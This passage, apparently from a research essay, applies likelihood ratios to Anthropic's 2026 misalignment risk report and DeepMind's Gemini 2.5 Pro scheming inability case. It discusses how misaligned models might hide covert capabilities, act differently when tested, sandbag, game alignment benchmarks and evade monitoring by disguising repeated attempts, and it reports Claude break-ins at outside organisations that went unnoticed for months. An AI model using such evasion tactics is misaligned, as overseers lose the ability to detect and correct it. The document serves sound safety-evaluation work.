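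A likelihood ratio of 0.072 can still suggest false precision, because it depends on a correlation that somebody estimated from a different system. The extra digits are useful for checking the arithmetic, but the safety case itself should give the ratio as "about 0.07, or 0.2 if the system can recognise the tests". The value at which the claim fails, here a 3% chance that the system can recognise the tests, is often more useful than either figure.

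Bloomfield and Rushby raise a different objection, that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. Rather than multiply probabilities, they want developers to consider and answer objections until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They first judge whether the argument is logically sound, yes or no, and calculate probabilities for its claims only if it is. They use those probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for judging the doubts that remain.

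The register is compatible with most of this, since Bloomfield and Rushby also use probabilities to decide whether evidence is strong enough. The register can help a developer choose which doubt to resolve first. In the example, more work on the judge would help little until the question of recognition is settled.

No developer can currently rule out that a dangerous system would recognise when it is being tested, so a safety case that depends on such tests cannot meet Bloomfield and Rushby's standard. They accept that some doubts will always remain, such as whether a third fault might occur in a system designed to tolerate two. When a doubt remains, the developer should estimate how likely the problem is and how bad it would be, decide consciously whether to accept the risk, and record that decision. A neat entry in a register can make an open doubt look settled, so a row whose claim fails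 under its rival should stay marked as open until the developer has changed the claim, found new evidence or obtained a named person's decision to accept the risk.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of structure. She thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that talk of auditing safety cases is premature given the state of the science. She wants investigators to concentrate on producing much more evidence and to publish it so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. The register would help with the vagueness, because nobody can fill in the withdrawal field for a claim that no observation could disprove. It would not supply the missing evidence, so when a question is still open, a developer should leave the likelihood model blank and describe the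 experiment that would provide one, rather than invent figures.

### Cost, gaming and redaction

Keeping a register for every test a developer runs would be a lot of work. The nuclear procedure limits the work by requiring less of it when the result is further from the acceptance guideline. If the risk is at least about ten times below the guideline, a qualitative argument about uncertainty is generally enough, and NRC staff would not normally audit the risk assessment. If the risk is close to the guideline, they expect calculations and would probably audit it. An AI developer could likewise start with the worst case for each assumption, and look for a realistic alternative only if the claim fails in that case.

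Developers can also share work between rows. Bloomfield and Rushby keep technical background outside the argument, in separate documents that specialists write and review. If twenty rows use the beta-binomial model, they can all refer to one document that explains it. The sensitivity cases in the example take a few minutes in a spreadsheet. Reading 1,000 live answers takes about 17 hours at a minute each. Positive controls take far more work, but a developer needs them to support a detection rate whether or not it keeps a register.

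Gaming is a more serious concern, because a developer that wants a good result can choose a weak rival, or a withdrawal observation that it would probably never see, such as a confirmed catastrophe. As a simple check for the second problem, the developer should give the chance of making the observation if the system is dangerous (99% in the example) and the chance if the system is acceptable.

An outside reviewer should check the choice of rival, and should be able to add a rival and either have the developer run the calculation or run it from the published counts. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "validity case" for AI systems, in which assessors ask which assumptions rule out other interpretations of the measurements. It warns that completing a checklist cannot establish that the evidence supports the claim, and it recommends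 independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution's incentives threaten a credible review. Most frontier safety cases meet at least one of these conditions. The paper also accepts that a decision can be justified without ruling out every other explanation, so a reviewer's new rival can block a release only if it is credible and would change the decision.

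Developers will also want to keep some entries secret. Barnett and Thiergart accept that publishing an assumption could alert malicious actors to a new threat. Some test prompts are dangerous in themselves, and companies protect commercial information. Cotra says that when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

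Most entries in a register reveal little that would help an attacker. The developer can usually publish the number of trials, how they are grouped, the likelihood model and the result under a rival model, even when it cannot publish the prompts. It should redact one entry at a time, say what kind of information it has removed and why, and show the full row to an independent reviewer. SB 53 already requires developers to explain redactions in the documents it covers in a similar way, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

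When a safety case gives no reason for an assumption, outside readers can assume the worst case. If the developer in the example withheld its evidence for a correlation of 0.1, a reader could set the correlation to 1. The likelihood ratio would then rise to 0.69 and the chance of danger to 41%, so the developer would have to release the evidence or give up the claim.

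## A worked review of two published safety cases

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Both developers set out their claims one by one, so a reader can look for the likelihood model behind each step. Outside reviewers have examined both cases.

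### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

The misalignment section of Anthropic's report covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, as of July 15, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the report's definition of misalignment. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave). A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it, so any claim about how much misalignment exists needs a likelihood model that connects misalignment to something people can observe.

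Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts: harm that arises naturally through one of eight listed pathways, harm that arises naturally in some other way, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered. The pathways include deliberately poor safety research, hidden flaws planted in code or training data to help later models, a model copying itself out of Anthropic's control, and interference with other AI developers or governments.

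Anthropic then divides the first part by type of misalignment. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it occurs over such a broad range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

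Eight claims support the overall rating:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to mitigate it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.
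7. The threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the eight pathways cover enough of the risk.
8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate grade | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
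| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, graded together with harm (Claim 4) | Low, graded together with chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

As Mowshowitz points out, the formula is true by definition, so the assumptions are all in the grades. The grades are words, so nobody can multiply them, but they can still be ranked. The overall risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so if the risk in Claim 8 is "low", the overall risk cannot be "very low", however strong the other claims are.

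### Claim 1 and misalignment that nobody has seen

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control it. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at reasoning in ways people cannot read, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. Most of this evidence comes from evaluations.

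Several later claims depend on Claim 1. Under Claim 2, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of covert misalignment in its current models. Under Claim 3, it says it never saw severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. In both cases it infers that there was probably none. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points to the same premise in Anthropic's April 2026 update on Mythos Preview. There Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, meaning one that consistently pursues a goal its developer does not want.

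To turn "we have seen nothing" into evidence, a reviewer needs two numbers. Let c be the chance that a severely misaligned model has strong covert capabilities, and let m be the chance that Anthropic would miss severe misalignment in a model without them. Assume, cautiously, that a model with strong covert capabilities always escapes notice, and that Anthropic never mistakes an acceptable model for a severely misaligned one. Then:

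likelihood ratio of seeing nothing = c + (1 − c) × m

| Chance that a misaligned model has strong covert capabilities (c) | Likelihood ratio if m is 10% | Likelihood ratio if m is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The ratio can never fall below c, just as evaluation awareness limits what repeated tests can show. If "unlikely" in Claim 1 means 10%, then seeing nothing lowers the odds of severe misalignment by a factor of ten at most. Making the ordinary checks ten times better, which cuts m from 10% to 1%, improves the ratio by a factor of only 1.7, so evidence about c is much more useful.

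In the formula, c is the chance that a severely misaligned model has strong covert capabilities, whereas Claim 1 concerns the chance that the models have them regardless of whether they are misaligned. c could be higher, because a model that stayed misaligned through Anthropic's training and tests may have done so by hiding its misalignment. A model with strong covert capabilities might also do badly on purpose when Anthropic tests for them. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by training a copy of the model to perform covert tasks as well as it can and measuring the result, and by using positive controls.

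Claude's four break-ins at other organisations provide some evidence about m. They came to light only in retrospective searches, and Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice misalignment. Anthropic did not find one break-in from January 2026 until August. The models were not trying to hide, since they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, yet routine checks missed their conspicuous behaviour for months. These incidents were less serious than the misalignment in Claim 3, and Anthropic has since searched far more widely, so m may now be lower. They are still evidence against assuming that m is small without measuring it.

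### Why a hidden problem would be harder to mitigate

Claim 6 concerns what would happen if Claim 3 were wrong. Suppose severe pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it. The chance that the model has strong covert capabilities is then:

c / [c + (1 − c) × m]

If c and m are both 10%, this is 53%. If m falls to 1%, it rises to 92%, because better checks catch most of the models that cannot hide. A reviewer therefore cannot use the detection rate for ordinary models to estimate how much harm Anthropic would prevent in this case.

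Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for a similar reason, that people are unlikely to have mitigated a problem they failed to detect. Anthropic recognises part of the difficulty, since it says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" and relies more on this kind of misalignment being rare than on its ability to contain it. But a wrong belief about covert capabilities could be a common cause, making the misalignment both more probable and harder to stop, so the two factors need a joint estimate.

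### Four arguments for "very unlikely"

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four narrower claims, each rating how likely severe pervasive misalignment is. It rates this "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models. It rates it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, partly because the resulting behaviour was not subtle. The other two ratings are "somewhat unlikely", based on how it trained the covered models, and "unlikely", based on its alignment assessment.

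Whether these four arguments together justify "very unlikely" depends on the reviewer's starting probability. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 25%, the arguments are independent, and each would alone bring the reviewer to its stated figure. A reviewer who started at 50% is implicitly using likelihood ratios of 1/9, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/729 and leave a probability of about 0.1%. For a reviewer who started at 25%, the two "somewhat unlikely" arguments change nothing and the other two each have a ratio of 1/3, so the final probability is about 3.6%.

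The four checks are probably not independent. The argument from earlier models assumes Claim 1, and the alignment assessment is weaker evidence if a model can hide its misalignment during it. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model would have passed all four checks for a single reason, the combined likelihood ratio cannot be below 0.1. The reviewer who started at 50% then cannot get below 9%, which is "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely" on this scale.

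Anthropic says it is less confident in the argument from deliberately misaligned models since the Hugging Face incident. The alignment assessment is also open to doubt. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and Mowshowitz reports that Claude's review of the assessment, printed in the Risk Report, included a similar concern. Anthropic considers such overfitting unlikely. It could test this by writing new assessments after training ends and keeping them away from anyone who trains the model.

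The argument also depends partly on the definition of "pervasive". If pervasive misalignment is the kind that training or testing should reveal, then failing to see it is, almost by definition, strong evidence against it. The remaining risk falls under Claim 4, which covers context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz observes that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model could behave well in every test and badly throughout deployment. Anthropic is rightly less confident in Claim 4 than in Claim 3, because Claim 4 has to cover this case with weaker versions of the same arguments. Anthropic adds that the models are not yet capable enough to succeed at everything a catastrophe would require.

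### From repeated attempts to mitigation

In Claim 5.1, Anthropic argues that it would probably stop one class of harm before it became catastrophic. The claim covers reversible threats that arise when Anthropic's own staff use the models, and it leaves out widespread deliberate underperformance. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that takes harmful actions will probably make many attempts.
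2. Many of those attempts will probably fall within activity that Anthropic monitors.
3. Monitoring will probably detect at least one.
4. Once Anthropic has detected one, it will probably mitigate the harm.

Let A, M, D and T be the probabilities of the four steps, each one calculated on the assumption that the steps before it have happened. Then:

chance that the harm is mitigated ≥ A × M × D × T

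The product is a minimum because Anthropic might also catch a model that makes only one attempt. If "probably" means 90% at every step, the minimum is 66%, and if it means 80%, the minimum is 41%. An overall minimum of 80% requires about 95% at each step.

The same chain determines how much Anthropic can learn from detecting no harmful attempts. If a misaligned model always escapes whenever one of the first three steps fails, and there are no false alarms:

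likelihood ratio of detecting nothing = 1 − A × M × D

A tenfold cut in the odds of danger requires each of the three steps to have a probability of about 97%.

D is the easiest of these to overestimate. Suppose a model makes 20 monitored attempts and monitoring catches 20% of attempts on average. If detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 99%, so even weak monitoring seems good enough. But if the model disguises every attempt in the same way, monitoring may catch either all of them or none, and D is then only 20%. The table sets A, M and T at 90%.

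| Detection across the 20 attempts | D | Likelihood ratio of detecting nothing | Minimum chance of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 0.20 | 72% |
| Independent, but with a 10% chance that monitoring cannot recognise this kind of action | 89% | 0.28 | 65% |
| All outcomes match | 20% | 0.84 | 15% |

Covert capabilities could weaken steps 2 and 3 together, since a model that knows where people are watching could avoid those places and disguise what it does elsewhere. Mowshowitz raises another problem with step 3, which is that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misaligned behaviour. Unless a dangerous attempt looks different from the minor misbehaviour around it, a person may dismiss it as routine even after a monitor flags it.

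Step 4 depends on how quickly attempts are detected. The January 2026 incident eventually counted as detected, but seven months is a long time for a model to keep making attempts. Anthropic limits Claim 5.1 to reversible threats and deals with irreversible ones in Claim 5.3. This division is sensible, but some reversible harms become harder to undo with time.

Anthropic could measure most of the chain by staging harmless attempts of several kinds across its internal systems, without warning the people who review alerts. The results would give M, D, T and the delay at each step. They would not give A, because staff choose how many attempts to stage, and a patient model might make only one.

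### What Anthropic states openly

A reader can do these calculations only because Anthropic wrote the claims down. It defines its terms, says which claims support which factors, and describes an internal model it had not released. It also says that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, which identifies Claim 1 as the most important assumption.

The limitations section lists four ways the argument could go wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Capabilities or propensities could change suddenly as models grow. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Each of these is a rival to a likelihood model in the argument, and the risk still has to be recalculated under each one, as the register requires. Mowshowitz complains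 that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from UK AISI's cyber tests, which bear directly on Claim 2. Anthropic published its assessment of the transcripts in October. A claim that depends on evidence still under review should have an expiry date, and Claim 2 needed regrading once that assessment was complete.

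The overall risk rating moved in the right direction. In April, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's news report *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In Mowshowitz's slightly different account, the claims imply a very low risk from the eight pathways, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

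Both explanations can be true, but they require different calculations. If the incidents are evidence of misalignment, their likelihood ratio should change the grades of the individual claims. If they are a reason to doubt the whole argument, they should instead raise the estimated chance that it is flawed. Anthropic would help readers by stating how much of the change each explanation accounts for.

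Claim 7 remains the hardest to check. Mowshowitz argues that dealing with eight listed threats is little evidence about an unlisted one, because the people who wrote the list also prepared for what was on it. A fair test would leave the list unchanged, wait for new incidents anywhere in the industry, and count how many fit a listed pathway. Claude's break-ins at outside organisations do not seem to fit any of the eight, though they were far from catastrophic.

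### What METR made of it

METR's October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, reached the same rating for different reasons. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

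That last doubt concerns the rating's likelihood ratio. Suppose Anthropic's methods would rate the risk "low" for 90% of models that pose a low risk and 60% of models that pose a high one. The rating then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and a reviewer who started at even odds would still put the chance of high risk at 40%. METR could agree with the rating because it had another reason to think the risk was low.

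An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation, and METR thought the July 2026 models might already have passed the early-warning threshold for automated research. This does not refute the argument about misalignment, because speeding up research is a different ability from sabotaging it undetected. But it does mean that METR's agreement about the July 2026 models gives little support to a "low" rating for their successors.

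Access to non-public material also affected the result. METR's reviewers saw the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have chosen too high a value for D. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. METR based its later review of the research section on much more non-public data.

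### DeepMind's inability case

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. They argue that the model could not succeed at scheming even if its aims were bad, so they do not need to prove that its aims are good. The first branch of the argument is a theory that a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who is overseeing it) to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on how it performed on test tasks.

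Anthropic uses an inability claim to interpret its other evidence, whereas DeepMind's inability claim is the conclusion. DeepMind's version has a useful form of redundancy, because the model has to have both abilities before the second branch fails. Let t be the chance that the theory is wrong and b the chance that the model has both abilities:

chance that the inability claim is wrong ≤ t + (1 − t) × b

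If each ability has a 10% chance of being present and the two are independent, b is 1%, and with t also at 10%, the limit is 11%. If the same training tends to produce both abilities, b could be as high as 10%, which would raise the limit to 19%. Better tests can reduce b but not t.

### How the outside review worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0 and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter developers' bias towards their own arguments. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

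Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, built its own model of the system, and worked out four ways in which the AI model might cause harm. Two members each went through one branch of the argument and criticised the other's work. Others weighed the evidence and searched for counterexamples. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation that built it.

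The reviewers found that DeepMind had not specified what counts as severe harm, whether the assured system includes tools and long-term memory, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees "internal deployment" covers. Without those details nobody can set W, the factor that links test results to deployment. DeepMind also left unclear whether it had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for deployment, which may be stricter than its purpose required. They also praised it as unusually explicit for a public justification.

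### Moderate and weak support

Two members of the team graded the evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They reported the result as a verbal grade on a five-point scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than as a likelihood ratio.

| Ability | The model lacks it on DeepMind's tests | The model lacks it in deployment |
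|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Barrett and colleagues chose not to give probabilities in their main text because they would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped and were not independent, and the main disagreements were about whether the tasks measured the right ability and whether the results would transfer to deployment. They say the outputs of this grading "were not directly useful", although the two people who did it found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles. Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying it if there is time.

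That admission should temper expectations of any method based on likelihood ratios, including the register. A grade of "weak" adds nothing to what the reviewers already suspected. A conditional figure might be more useful because it can suggest an experiment. Suppose a capable model would fail DeepMind's tests 10% of the time by chance, and an incapable one would always fail. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. But if 40% of capable models would show the ability only with the tools and accumulated context of real deployment, the ratio rises to 0.46. The 40% is invented, but the calculation shows why the next step is to rerun the tests with those tools and that context. This would address the reviewers' point about transfer, but not their point that probabilities can differ greatly between reviews.

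Sandbagging raises the ratio in the same way. The reviewers note that DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro had performed to its full ability. If the same incentive led the model to underperform on both sets of tests, the two branches of evidence would fail together.

### Whether severe harm needs stealth

DeepMind gives less evidence for the first branch than for the second. One premise is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. To support the claim that situational awareness is necessary, DeepMind cites expert consensus, but the reviewers judged that the two sources show only that such awareness comes in degrees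 and matters for safety.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm in both cases, without any stealth.

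The safety case does not define severe harm, so how much these examples count depends on the definition used. The reviewers' own definition includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident, so CrowdStrike qualifies but Knight Capital does not. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and by that standard even CrowdStrike might not qualify. CrowdStrike still gives a reason to doubt the theory, because a misaligned model with the same access could cause at least that much damage with one accepted change.

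The theory may also fail when somebody else uses the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a largely different team, starts from DeepMind's case and describes an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Such a company would have different oversight from Google, and faulty code might already be in robots it had shipped. The team found that customers like this would benefit from safety cases they could build on, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

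### Assumptions to test in each case

In the table, "implied" marks an assumption that the argument needs but that is not one of its stated claims.

| Case | Assumption | Stated? | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Yes, as Claim 1 and as a limitation | Train a copy to do covert tasks as well as it can, then measure it |
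| Anthropic | A severely misaligned model is no better at hiding than other models | Implied | Positive controls built in several ways, including some trained to hide |
| Anthropic | The arguments for Claim 3 do not share a cause of failure | Implied | Run all four checks on the same controls and count joint misses |
| Anthropic | A harmful model will make many attempts | Yes, in Claim 5.1 | Observe how often controls with a hidden aim act when free to choose |
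| Anthropic | Monitoring covers many of the attempts and detects at least one | Yes, in Claim 5.1 | Unannounced staged attempts across internal systems |
| Anthropic | Separate attempts give separate chances of detection | Implied | Repeat each staged attempt with the same disguise and compare outcomes |
| Anthropic | The eight pathways cover enough of the risk | Yes, as Claim 7 | Fix the list, then count how many new incidents fit it |
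| DeepMind | Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness | Yes | Define severe harm, then search incident records for counterexamples |
| DeepMind | Default oversight stops people from causing severe harm | Yes | Exercises in which staff try to get a harmless but forbidden change accepted |
| DeepMind | The test tasks measure the abilities that matter in deployment | In part | Rerun the tests with the deployed tools, memory and context |
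| DeepMind | The model did not underperform on purpose | Implied | Train the model on the tasks and see whether its scores jump |
| DeepMind | The conclusion will hold until the next round of testing | In part | Set the score that would withdraw the claim, and retest after each major change |
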